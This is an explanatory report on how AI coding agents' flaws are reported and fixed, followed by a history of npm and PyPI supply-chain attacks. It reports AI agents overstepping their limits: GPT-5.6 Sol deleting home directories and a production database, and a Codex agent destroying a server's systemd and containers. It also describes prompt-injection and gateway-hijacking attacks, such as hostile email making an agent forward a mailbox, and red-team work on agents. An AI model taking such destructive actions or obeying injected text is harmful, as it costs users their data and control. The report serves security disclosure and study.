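An agent can also cost its owner money by wearing out hardware. On 14 June 2026, a GitHub user reported in Codex issue #28224 that the program was writing diagnostic logs to disk almost continuously. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Codex has a bug that could kill your SSD* reports that the drive had received about 37 TB of writes in 21 days, a rate of roughly 640 TB a year. Solid-state drives wear out as programs write to them, so leaving Codex running could make a drive fail early. OpenAI released a new version four days after the user's report. Tutorial of Life (2026), a programmer's blog, found that the release notes mentioned a fix to the database software involved, but that the bug remained and the issue was still open.

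A similar failure occurred with OpenClaw in the York study, where an agent retried a task all night and used about two million tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. No outsider gained anything in either case, so neither fits a system that scores what an attacker can do.

Trackers can also show roughly which reports are still waiting. In the York sample, 43 issues (24%) are open, but an open issue may already have a reply and a closed one may have no fix. Studies that use only closed issues, such as the one by Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, cannot measure neglect. Single reports are also hard to judge. In Codex issue #59060, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger put the cost of one session at more than $10,000. The issue gives only the account of this user, a business subscriber running a GPT-6 model, so a reader can't establish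 what the agent did or which protections were on.

### How OpenAI explained the GPT-5.6 deletions

Complaints get a fuller answer when many people make them at once. In July 2026, developers wrote on X that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac and that the programmer Bruno Lemos lost a production database.

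On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the file deletions that OpenAI had found in "a handful of reports" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wrote that they most commonly happened in Full Access mode, without the sandbox or auto-review. The model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home directory, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* replaced "most commonly" with the stronger "almost always".

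Under this explanation, users could reduce the risk by keeping the sandbox and auto-review on. It fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's, because deleting a home directory would not normally destroy a production database. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. In the company's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol had been more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data. There was still little to fix by the standards of a vulnerability record, because the users had switched the protections off and the model had made a mistake.

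### What stays in private channels

Many cases leave public view once a company starts to investigate. On Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe reported that Claude, running in Google's coding tool Antigravity, had deleted a week's work. In reply, Saw_Moe received an apology, a statement that internal teams would investigate, and a recommendation to file a bug report through the product. Other users who lost files the same way could read the apology but could not follow the investigation.

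Businesses that buy an agent often have a support contract and little reason to describe a failure publicly. Agent makers also learn of accidents from their own staff. Outsiders know of the cases in Anthropic's internal incident log only because the company chose to publish them.

Security testers also report some weaknesses privately. Eykholt and colleagues found weaknesses in the two commercial agents they tested and reported them directly to the teams responsible. Their paper names neither product, so customers cannot learn from it that their agent was affected.

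## How is a reported flaw judged, fixed and made public?

OpenClaw, Anthropic and OpenAI all accept private reports of flaws. In early 2026 OpenClaw's maintainers, most of them volunteers, fixed two serious flaws within about two days of the reports. The makers differ mainly in what they accept as a flaw. OpenClaw rejects reports in which hostile text only causes the agent to use powers it already has, and Anthropic gave a similar answer to TrustFall, a report about Claude Code. OpenAI accepts some such reports and offers rewards for them, in a programme separate from the one for security vulnerabilities.

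### What each maker asks for

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) began as a short page. The version of 8 February asked for steps to reproduce the flaw, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. It put Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who had found hundreds of exposed control panels, in charge of security and trust. It offered no bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw), called the project "a labor of love" and suggested that people send fixes. It excluded reports about gateways exposed to the public internet, uses that the documentation advised against, and prompt injection attacks.

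By version 2026.2.19, OpenClaw was asking for "vetted reports" because AI scanners were producing so many findings. A later version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* is about six times as long as the February one and requires eight items in each report, including advice on how to fix the flaw. For the fastest handling, a reporter must also name the exact file, function and lines, demonstrate the flaw on a current version, and tie the harm to a documented trust boundary. Maintainers may close a report that lacks any of this.

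Such demands are reasonable for a project that was receiving about a dozen reports a day, but they are easier for professionals to meet. An owner who notices that the agent answered a stranger may have found a real flaw without being able to name the faulty line of code.

The longer policy also narrowed the exclusion of prompt injection. A report now qualifies if the hostile text gets the attacker past a login, a tool rule, the sandbox or an approval. The same test applies to the other findings that OpenClaw's documentation from May lists as "not vulnerabilities by design", and to those the policy adds.

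| Finding | Why OpenClaw closes it |
|---|---|
| Hostile text makes the agent run a command | OpenClaw assumes that someone can manipulate the model |
| One user of a shared gateway reads another's chats | everyone who passes the gateway's login counts as a trusted operator |
| Hostile text in the agent's memory files influences it later | anyone who can edit those files already counts as trusted |
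| A setting labelled "dangerous" weakens a protection | the owner chose to turn it on |
| A plugin runs commands with the gateway's rights | plugins are trusted code, which the owner chose to install |

Anthropic takes vulnerability reports about Claude Code through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software makers. Anthropic asks researchers for detailed steps and for time to fix the flaw before they publish, but its instructions set no deadline for either side. Users can also report suspicious behaviour with a command inside Claude Code, without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

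OpenAI's public Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws, such as access to data beyond a user's permissions. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could do real harm without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes the new programme as rewarding reports of design or implementation problems that lead to material harm. One category is prompt injection that makes a user's agent leak private information or do something harmful. OpenAI's announcement names its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", which plausibly include Codex. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own content rules, are out of scope.

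A hijacking reported to OpenAI must work at least half the time. This spares the company's staff from reports they cannot reproduce, but an attacker may need a much lower success rate. If each hostile email has an independent one-in-five chance of working, ten emails have about an 89% chance of at least one success.

### One flaw from report to publication

CVE-2026-25253 let a malicious web page take over an OpenClaw gateway through the owner's browser. The control panel could be made to send the gateway's access token to an attacker, who could then give commands as the owner. Steinberger's list of worthless reports includes "if I already have the token I can do bad things". The CVE-2026-25253 report was different because it showed how a stranger could get the token.

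Two security companies found the flaw separately. Branquinho (2026) reports in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* that the automated tester of his company, Ethiack, confirmed it on 26 January without human help. Ethiack reported it that evening, and the maintainers asked for a proposed fix, which Ethiack sent the next day. The fix entered OpenClaw's main code on 28 January, about 51 hours after the report. The control panel now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, contained the fix (The Hacker News, 2026).

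The second finder was Mav Levin of the company depthfirst. He told The Hacker News that OpenClaw had built its sandbox and approval prompts to contain the model, though users might expect them to limit the damage. An attacker with the owner's token could switch them off.

Accounts of the flaw disagree about when it became public. Ethiack's account is the earliest, from 29 January. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official CVE record, and depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) both date from 1 February. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), a duplicate entry that GitHub later withdrew, is from the first hour of 2 February. Its replacement, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), is from late the same day, when GitHub reviewed the notice, but OpenClaw may have posted it earlier. The University of Toronto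 gives the date as 3 February.

The GitHub advisory makes clear that every version before 2026.1.29 was vulnerable. depthfirst's write-up gave 2026.1.24-1 as the last vulnerable version, so someone running a build from the days in between could have wrongly thought it safe.

Ethiack's post is dated a day before the release that included the fix. In it, Ethiack told readers to update and linked to working attack code, but later revised the post and may have added the link then. Coordinated disclosure means publishing once a fix exists, and the fix was already in the source code. But most owners install releases, so some may have been exposed to a published flaw before they had an ordinary update to install.

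### ClawJacked and a comparable flaw in Claude Code

Four weeks later, a web page could still take over some gateways through a different flaw, known as ClawJacked. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the gateway did not limit password guesses from the owner's own computer, so a page open in the owner's browser could make hundreds of guesses per second. Once the page had the password, OpenClaw accepted it as a trusted device without asking the owner. The maintainers pushed a fix in less than 24 hours. The Hacker News (2026) dates the release, version 2026.2.25, to 26 February, the same day Oasis Security published its account.

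Oasis Security described a flaw that let any website take full control of an agent. OpenClaw's advisory, preserved in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), called the same flaw "serious, but conditional", because an attack worked only if the gateway used a password instead of a long random token and the password was guessable. The advisory is right that many gateways did not meet both conditions. But OpenClaw had until recently accepted one-letter passwords, so a gateway that used a password could easily meet the second condition.

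The severity ratings reflect the same disagreement. Oasis Security reported that the OpenClaw team classed the flaw as high. GitHub's database lists it as moderate, with scores of 7.5 under version 3 of the CVSS scoring system and 5.7 under version 4. ClawJacked received its own number, CVE-2026-32025, only on 19 March, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026). Before then, some coverage, such as Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents*, gave it the number of the January flaw. An owner who looked up that number would have found version 2026.1.29 listed as safe, although it was vulnerable to ClawJacked.

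The closest commercial match is the 2025 flaw in Claude Code's extension for code editors, which also accepted connections from malicious web pages.

| | CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw | ClawJacked, OpenClaw | CVE-2025-52882, Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 26 January 2026 | less than a day before the fix | no date in the CVE record |
| Fix released | 30 January 2026 | 26 February 2026 | 13 June 2025 |
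| CVE published | 1 February 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 24 June 2025 |
| Delay from release to CVE | 2 days | 21 days | 11 days |

Anthropic and OpenClaw can't be compared on how fast they fixed flaws, because only the OpenClaw cases have a known starting point. The delay before the CVE differs more between the two OpenClaw flaws than between OpenClaw and Anthropic, partly because different outside bodies handled the OpenClaw numbers. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, handled the first, and the security company VulnCheck handled the second. Professional security companies reported both OpenClaw flaws with complete demonstrations, so the two cases show how quickly OpenClaw could act on excellent reports but are weak evidence of how it handles average ones.

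### Is it a vulnerability when an agent obeys hostile text?

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the receipt-finding agent to forward its owner's whole mailbox, and the agent does so. The agent used access its owner had given it, and nobody stole a password or escaped from a sandbox. OpenClaw would close a report of this as out of scope.

The maintainers have a good argument for not treating manipulation of the model as a vulnerability in itself. They already assume that hostile text can manipulate the model, so a report that it did so gives them no new information and identifies no faulty code. The vulnerability process is meant to end with a fixed version, and no version of OpenClaw can guarantee that the model will never obey a stranger. If the maintainers published an advisory for every phrasing that worked, owners would struggle to find the urgent ones. Owners can reduce the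 agent's powers, and the documentation includes a ready-made configuration that blocks commands and file tools and leaves the agent mostly able to send messages.

This argument's main weakness is that it depends on limits most owners do not have. With the sandbox off and no approval prompts, hostile text on a standard installation often has no boundary to cross. The fewer protections OpenClaw switches on by default, the fewer reports of prompt injection can qualify. The boundary can also move when the defaults change. In early February, depthfirst described prompts before dangerous commands as OpenClaw's default. By May, the documentation described running commands without prompts as the intentional default. If both descriptions were accurate, an attack that skipped the prompt would have crossed a boundary in February but not in May.

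The rule about memory files has a similar gap. OpenClaw assumes that the owner already trusts anyone who can edit these files. But the agent can edit them too, so a hostile email might cause it to save an instruction that influences later conversations, even though the sender never had access to the files.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objected in OpenClaw's post on its security that they had run the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, and had presented the results as what ordinary users get. He noted that the paper later acknowledged the disabled guardrails. His complaint about the administrator rights and guardrails is fair, but his complaint about the missing sandbox is weaker, since a new installation doesn't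 have one switched on either.

The maintainers do treat some injected text as a vulnerability. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), an automated list, includes two CVEs published on 19 February, eleven days after the policy had put prompt injection attacks out of scope. In one, OpenClaw copied the descriptions of Slack channels into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation (CVE-2026-24764). In the other, it copied in the name of the folder where it was running without cleaning the name first (CVE-2026-27001). In both cases the harness put strangers' words in the place meant for the developer's rules, which a programmer could fix, but the forwarded mailbox case has no equivalent fix.

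OpenAI's second programme avoids part of the dispute by letting researchers report a hijacked agent without first proving that it is a vulnerability. OpenAI's staff can then decide which team should handle the report. OpenClaw would need people to read such reports and money to pay for them, and it has no budget for bounties, according to its policy. It could still keep a list of demonstrated injections without giving them CVEs, which would help owners judge how much access to grant.

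### How Anthropic answered TrustFall

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, raised the same question about a different kind of permission. A project can include settings that start MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent extra tools. If the user tells Claude Code to trust a malicious project's folder, the project can start a program that runs outside any sandbox with all the user's rights. The program starts by itself, so the attacker does not have to fool the model.

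Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model because it considers a user who trusts a folder to have consented to everything in the project's configuration. It had fixed CVE-2025-59536 because that flaw started programs from the configuration before the user had answered whether to trust the folder. Anthropic considers starting them after the user agrees to be intended behavior.

Adversa AI, which sells security services for AI systems, accepted that Anthropic could draw its boundary there but objected that users were not told what they were agreeing to. Before version 2.1, the question included a warning that project settings could run code and an option to trust the folder while keeping MCP servers off. The newer question includes the information that Claude Code can "read, edit, and execute files here" but omits that a program might reach files elsewhere on the computer. Adversa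 AI also found the treatment inconsistent, because a project that tries to turn on bypassPermissions triggers a red warning with refusal as the default answer. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence.

Anthropic's position is coherent, and any maker has to give a user's consent some weight. But consent is a weaker defence when the question put to the user has become less informative, and a more informative one is clearly possible. Adversa AI tested three other command-line agents, and all of them also started a project's programs after the user agreed to trust the project. Google's Gemini CLI first listed the programs by name, Cursor's agent gave a general warning about them, and GitHub's Copilot, like Claude Code, did not mention them.

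The consent argument is weakest for automated runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't ask the trust question when it runs without a user. If a company uses it to review proposed code changes automatically, a stranger's proposal could include settings that start a program on the company's server before anyone has looked at the proposal. The company chose to run the agent there, but nobody consented to those settings.

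Adversa AI wanted Anthropic to ignore the relevant settings when they come from inside a project. It noted that Anthropic had already fixed three flaws involving project settings within six months, one at a time. Adversa AI regarded the problem as a shared convention rather than a separate bug to disclose to each company, so it records only Anthropic's response.

### Reports written by machines

Steinberger described how AI tools changed maintainers' work by making security reports easy to write. Advisories used to be rare, and a project would stop other work to handle one. He found five a year annoying, but at fifteen a day the old process no longer worked. The bad reports, like those that led curl to end its bug bounty, sounded technical and mentioned real functions but contained nothing an attacker could use.

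Trail of Bits found one cause of inflated severity ratings when it used AI models to search other projects' code. Without guidance, the models tended to rate everything as critical. This fits OpenClaw's experience, where maintainers closed most reports rated critical. Trail of Bits found duplicates fairly easy to remove automatically, but filtering out false alarms and correcting severity were harder. Project-specific documentation, including a threat model and severity criteria, helped most.

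Researchers and their scanners can therefore use OpenClaw's long policy to discard weak findings before anyone submits them. A scanner that follows the policy will also ignore whatever the policy excludes, including problems that deserve another look, such as the memory files.

Some machine-written reports are useful. Ethiack's automated tester found CVE-2026-25253 in under two hours, and depthfirst's scanner flagged the same weakness. Ethiack had a second program check the finding, and people then sent the maintainers a fix. A ban on reports from AI tools would have kept out one of the most useful reports OpenClaw received. Maintainers can instead filter reports by quality by requiring a working demonstration, although checking it takes them time.

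### Who does the work

Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have day jobs and review reports and fixes in their spare time. Steinberger used to publish releases alone. By the time of his post, he shared that job with a foundation employee, and each release had to pass scripted checks and be approved. A program called ClawSweeper sorts incoming issues and proposed changes. The maintainers worked quickly and sometimes broke features for people running OpenClaw on a single machine to close a flaw that mainly threatened shared installations.

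Companies supply much of the rest:

- Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on security and stability, and its internal security team has a direct line to the project for exchanging information about vulnerabilities.
- NVIDIA contributed engineering time and worked on two related projects, NemoClaw and OpenShell.
- Microsoft and GitHub helped through GitHub's fund for securing open-source software.
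- OpenAI provides Codex Security and the use of its models.

These sponsors use OpenClaw or sell services around it, and OpenAI also sells a competing product. Tencent's cloud hosts many of the OpenClaw gateways that scanners have found, so it has reason to want flaws fixed quickly. Its direct line could also let it learn of unfixed flaws before other hosting companies do, depending on what the project shares, which Steinberger did not specify.

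Patch the Planet, the programme behind the Trail of Bits audit of OpenClaw, is meant to spare maintainers the work of sorting reported flaws. According to OpenAI, the engineers reproduce each finding, check it against the project's threat model, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They also write fixes, and the maintainers decide which to accept and how to disclose the flaws. In the first week, Trail of Bits sent the 19 projects 64 proposed changes and filed 51 public issues. By the time it reported the results, maintainers had accepted 37 of the changes, and 19 of the issues had been closed with a fix. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report.

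These results are better than a flood of unchecked reports would produce, but they depend on dozens of professional engineers whose time OpenAI's partner set aside. Participating projects also receive OpenAI subscriptions and credits, so the programme is partly a way to introduce maintainers to OpenAI's products. OpenClaw was not among the first participants OpenAI named. Small agent projects outside the programme still rely on whoever has spare time to sort reports.

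### What EU law requires since September 2026

None of these policies requires a maker to report a flaw to the authorities, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) does in some cases. The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

A company that supplies software commercially in the EU must report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting. It must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For severe security incidents that affect the product, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the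 second notice. The company must also inform affected users. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have these duties for installable agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they help develop the software, and severe incidents only if these affect the systems they provide for its development, such as a server that builds releases. Authorities cannot fine stewards under the Act, but a company that ignores its reporting duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

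The OpenClaw Foundation probably qualifies as a steward, since it employs staff to maintain software that companies run in production. Steinberger would not have qualified in January, when he was working alone in his spare time, because a steward has to be a legal entity and the Act largely leaves out hobby projects that nobody sells. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw, as Microsoft does with Scout, has a manufacturer's full duties for that product, including for flaws in its OpenClaw code.

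The two OpenClaw flaws of early 2026 predate these duties. The flaws probably would not have triggered the duties anyway, because the published evidence describes demonstrations by researchers and no attacks on real users. On 3 February, CISA's note in the CVE record for the first flaw listed only a proof of concept.

The Act defines a vulnerability more broadly than OpenClaw or Anthropic does. Its definition covers any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit and does not refer to the maker's trust boundary. If criminals were using hostile emails to hijack agents, regulators could decide that the maker had to report the weakness, even though the maker would close the same finding as out of scope.

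## What did the npm and PyPI malware waves teach?

The reporting processes of OpenClaw, Anthropic and OpenAI deal with flaws in each maker's own code. A supply-chain attack can harm users even if that code has no flaws, because the malicious code arrives in other software they chose to install. npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, have dealt with such attacks for years. The attacks with the widest reach hijacked packages that people already trusted. The registries now often remove malicious releases within hours, so users who wait a few days before installing new versions avoid many of them.

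### What does installing a package involve?

A package registry is a public service where anyone can download packages, which are bundles of reusable code. npm is the largest, with over 30,000 packages published each day, according to its owner, GitHub. npm scans every version for malware, but nobody has to approve a package before it appears.

When a programmer installs a package with one command, the installer also downloads everything the package depends on, then everything those packages depend on. As Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues explained in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (2022), a modern application can have hundreds or thousands of these dependencies, and strangers wrote most of its code.

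Version ranges and install scripts make this riskier. A package that accepts a range of versions of a dependency can pick up fixes automatically, but it can pick up malware the same way. Many packages also run a script during installation, so malicious code can run with the user's permissions before anyone uses the package.

Installing a package therefore means trusting its author and every author further down the chain, and trusting that no outsider controls their accounts or build systems. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes research by the data company Databricks on about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were hijacked versions of legitimate packages, but they accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads. The figures are monthly snapshots, so they must include many downloads of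 clean versions. They show how many people the attackers could have reached, which is more than the number they infected.

### event-stream: a package changes hands

event-stream was a small npm package for handling streams of data, with between 1.5 and 2 million downloads a week. Its author had published more than 450 packages. In August or early September 2018, a stranger offered to help maintain event-stream, and the author gave the newcomer full publishing rights.

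The newcomer made several harmless changes and then, on 9 September, added a dependency on the package flatmap-stream. On 5 October, a new version of flatmap-stream was released that contained hidden malicious code. Because event-stream accepted any compatible version of flatmap-stream, and many projects accepted any compatible version of event-stream, the code spread without anyone choosing it.

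On most machines the code did nothing. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, it targeted users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that no affected version had been released to the public, but later confirmed that several had. The narrow target helped the attack stay hidden. A programmer reported an odd warning on 29 October, and another suspected an attack on 20 November. npm removed the package on 26 November, the day someone told its security team. The malicious version had been available for 52 days. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) put the downloads at 8 million.

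The rightful owner had handed over the package, so the attacker did not need to steal a password. Stronger logins cannot prevent such a handover, and a volunteer with hundreds of packages has little reason to turn down help.

### ua-parser-js: a stolen account

ua-parser-js identifies a visitor's browser and device, and it had nearly 8 million downloads a week in 2021. On 22 October of that year, someone used its developer's npm account to publish three versions that mined cryptocurrency and stole login details. They stayed up for about four hours. CISA's *Malware Discovered in Popular NPM Package, ua-parser-js* (2021) urged users to update the same day.

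Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021) describes a possible origin of the hijack. On 5 October, a seller on a Russian hacking forum offered access to an npm account for $20,000. The seller said the account had no two-factor login and its package had more than 7 million installations a week. That figure fits ua-parser-js, but Rapid7 found no proof that it was the same account.

The developer guessed that people had downloaded the malicious versions about 188,000 times, according to The Daily Swig's *Developer moves quickly to address vulnerabilities after his account was compromised*. He multiplied the normal download rate by four hours, which assumes that everyone downloaded the newest version. The true number was probably lower because many projects specify an exact version.

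### Shai-Hulud: a worm that steals credentials to spread

On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself between victims). According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the attackers had taken over maintainers' accounts and added malicious install scripts to popular packages. The scripts searched each machine for credentials. If the victim published packages, the worm could use the stolen credentials to infect those too.

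CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm also looked for GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180 on the same day. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware.

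A second wave followed on 24 November. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (Fortuna, 2025) cites the security company Aikido's count of 425 affected packages, with 132 million monthly downloads. BeyondMachines reports other counts ranging from 492 to 1,000 packages. The attackers got in through an automated workflow at the software company PostHog that ran code proposed by outsiders. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) notes that the new version of the malware collected more kinds of secrets and could destroy data.

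The worm published what it stole in public GitHub repositories, sometimes under an unrelated victim's account, so a company could not rule out a leak by checking only its own account. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, covers more than 30,000 of these repositories. Two packages, from Postman and AsyncAPI, caused over 60% of the infections. Of all infections, 23% were on developers' own machines, and most of the rest were on automated build and test systems, which often hold publishing credentials.

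The stolen data contained up to 400,000 different strings that looked like secrets, but the attackers' own tool had verified only about 2.5% of them, and more than half of those were tokens that expire quickly. A bug also seems to have stopped the worm from collecting cloud secrets as intended. Still, Wiz found hundreds of working credentials, and more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid on 1 December. Removing the packages stopped most new infections within a day but did not cancel the stolen tokens. GitHub warned that attackers could save such tokens for a new campaign weeks or months later.

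### Floods of fake packages

Attackers also publish large numbers of new packages under names that people might mistype or confuse with a real project. PyPI has twice stopped accepting new users and projects because of this. In a notice of 20 May 2023, reproduced by Sophos, PyPI's administrators explained that malicious projects were arriving faster than they could respond, partly because several of them were on leave. They lifted the suspension a day later, according to The Stack. The second suspension lasted from 02:16 to 12:56 UTC on 28 March 2024, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024).

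In 2025, one campaign created more than 250 accounts and 1,500 projects on PyPI. PyPI removed the projects and disabled the accounts without closing registration. Closing registration stops attackers from creating accounts in bulk, but it also shuts out honest newcomers, and attackers can still hijack packages through existing accounts.

Floods of malicious packages produce large totals. The security company Sonatype counted 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. The Databricks data suggests that most reach few people, but obscurity can also help malware last. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023, more than three years before the article appeared.

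### The waves of 2026

In March 2026, one stolen token led to attacks on several projects. Akamai traced the attacks to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. A group called TeamPCP had stolen a GitHub token from the project and used it three weeks later. The group then used other stolen credentials to put malware into two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, a library for a communications service. LiteLLM lets a program call models from many AI companies, so a machine that runs it often holds paid keys to several of them.

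PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in two and a half hours. From LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of all installs had fetched the newest version automatically. If the same share applied to ua-parser-js in 2021, its developer's estimate of 188,000 downloads would fall to about 75,000–94,000.

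npm had three larger waves, in May, June and August, all with the same family of self-spreading malware. Outside them, Databricks found only a few hijacked packages a month. On 1 June, attackers altered at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack to one employee's GitHub account.

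The August wave included a worm called ChainDrop. On 5 August, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave Aikido's count, three times as high. The attackers had taken over GitHub accounts connected to popular libraries such as Keyv and Cacheable. The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly traffic, so far fewer machines must have been infected.

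### Logins and publishing credentials

Two-factor login asks for a code or a physical key in addition to the password. PyPI has required it for publishing since the start of 2024. It would probably have stopped a buyer who had only the password to an account like the one on the Russian forum. But a fake website can trick a maintainer into typing the code as well. In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained several very popular npm packages, fell for an email that told him to reset his two-factor login. He explained that it "looked very legitimate", as quoted on fasterthanli.me.

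GitHub plans to replace typed codes on npm with hardware-based logins, which a fake site cannot copy the way it can copy typed codes. Since June 2026, GitHub has also put high-impact npm accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This gives the owner time to notice a takeover before the thief can publish anything.

Passwords matter less if attackers can steal a publishing token, which lets a program publish without a person logging in. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from an approved build system, which gets a new short-lived credential each time. PyPI introduced this in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026) lists it first among its recommendations. A thief could not have saved such a credential for three weeks,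 as TeamPCP did with the GitHub token it stole. If a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, someone may be publishing it with stolen credentials from another machine.

npm revoked its old long-lived tokens in December 2025. The share of malicious packages that looked for npm tokens peaked at 22% in March 2026 and stayed below 5% from May. This fits the idea that tokens had become less worth stealing, but Databricks did not establish the cause. Nor had all the long-lived tokens gone. GitHub had proposed a limit of seven days, but OffSeq's *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* pointed out that developers could still create 90-day tokens that skip two-factor login.

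Trusted publishing also fails if the attacker controls the approved build system. According to Databricks, the malware in the June wave used trusted publishing to republish every package under one vendor's name in a single day. The vendor was probably Red Hat. Attackers also used hijacked build systems to publish the most downloaded of the packages compromised in August. Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until an owner approves it with two-factor login. Control of the build system is then not enough to release a version, but maintainers have to turn staged publishing on.

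### Build records and install scripts

Signed build records, which npm calls provenance, show which source code and build system produced a package. They expose a release that someone built on their own computer and passed off as official, but they do not show that the code is safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release with a valid record, which showed only that the package came from the expected place.

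npm's change to install scripts has better evidence behind it. In June 2026, GitHub announced that npm version 12 would disable them by default, with an option to approve particular ones. Wiz found that 99% of the infections in November 2025 had started from such a script. In the Databricks study, attackers had added or changed install scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions, against 4% of the packages they created themselves. The change should therefore block the usual route of the worms. Attackers can still put malware in the package's ordinary code, which runs when a program uses it, but that is slower and gives defenders more time.

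### Quarantine and delay

Quarantine makes a suspicious package unavailable while administrators look into it. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first report, with the help of 13 reports from users. For Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine automatically, but 117 minutes after the first report. So in these two cases, automation saved staff time but did not make the response faster.

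npm has a person confirm each detection before it removes anything. With 30,000 packages a day, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would block hundreds of honest releases daily.

Even a fast quarantine comes too late for people who install a malicious version in its first hours. Users can protect themselves by setting their installer to ignore very recent versions. PyPI gives three days as an example, and since July 2026 GitHub's update tool Dependabot has waited at least three days by default. The table shows how this delay would have worked in the main cases.

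| Attack | Time from malicious release to removal | Would a three-day delay have protected users? |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | 52 days | no |
| ua-parser-js, 2021 | about 4 hours | yes |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 (PostHog, Postman and AsyncAPI) | about 6 to 8.5 hours at most | yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | yes |

The times for November run from Aikido's first recorded infection, at 03:16 GMT, to the companies' own reports of removal. BeyondMachines dates the start of the attack to 21 November, three days before its detection. If so, a three-day delay would have left almost no margin.

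Waiting to install new releases also delays fixes. In OpenClaw's busiest period, an owner who always waited three days would often have run a version with a published flaw. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security updates immediately. Waiting also works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Security companies scan new releases, but users who had installed LiteLLM also reported its malware, and there would be fewer such users if everyone waited. Willison noted that one of them, Callum McMahon, used Claude to confirm the malicious code in an isolated container and to find PyPI's security contact.

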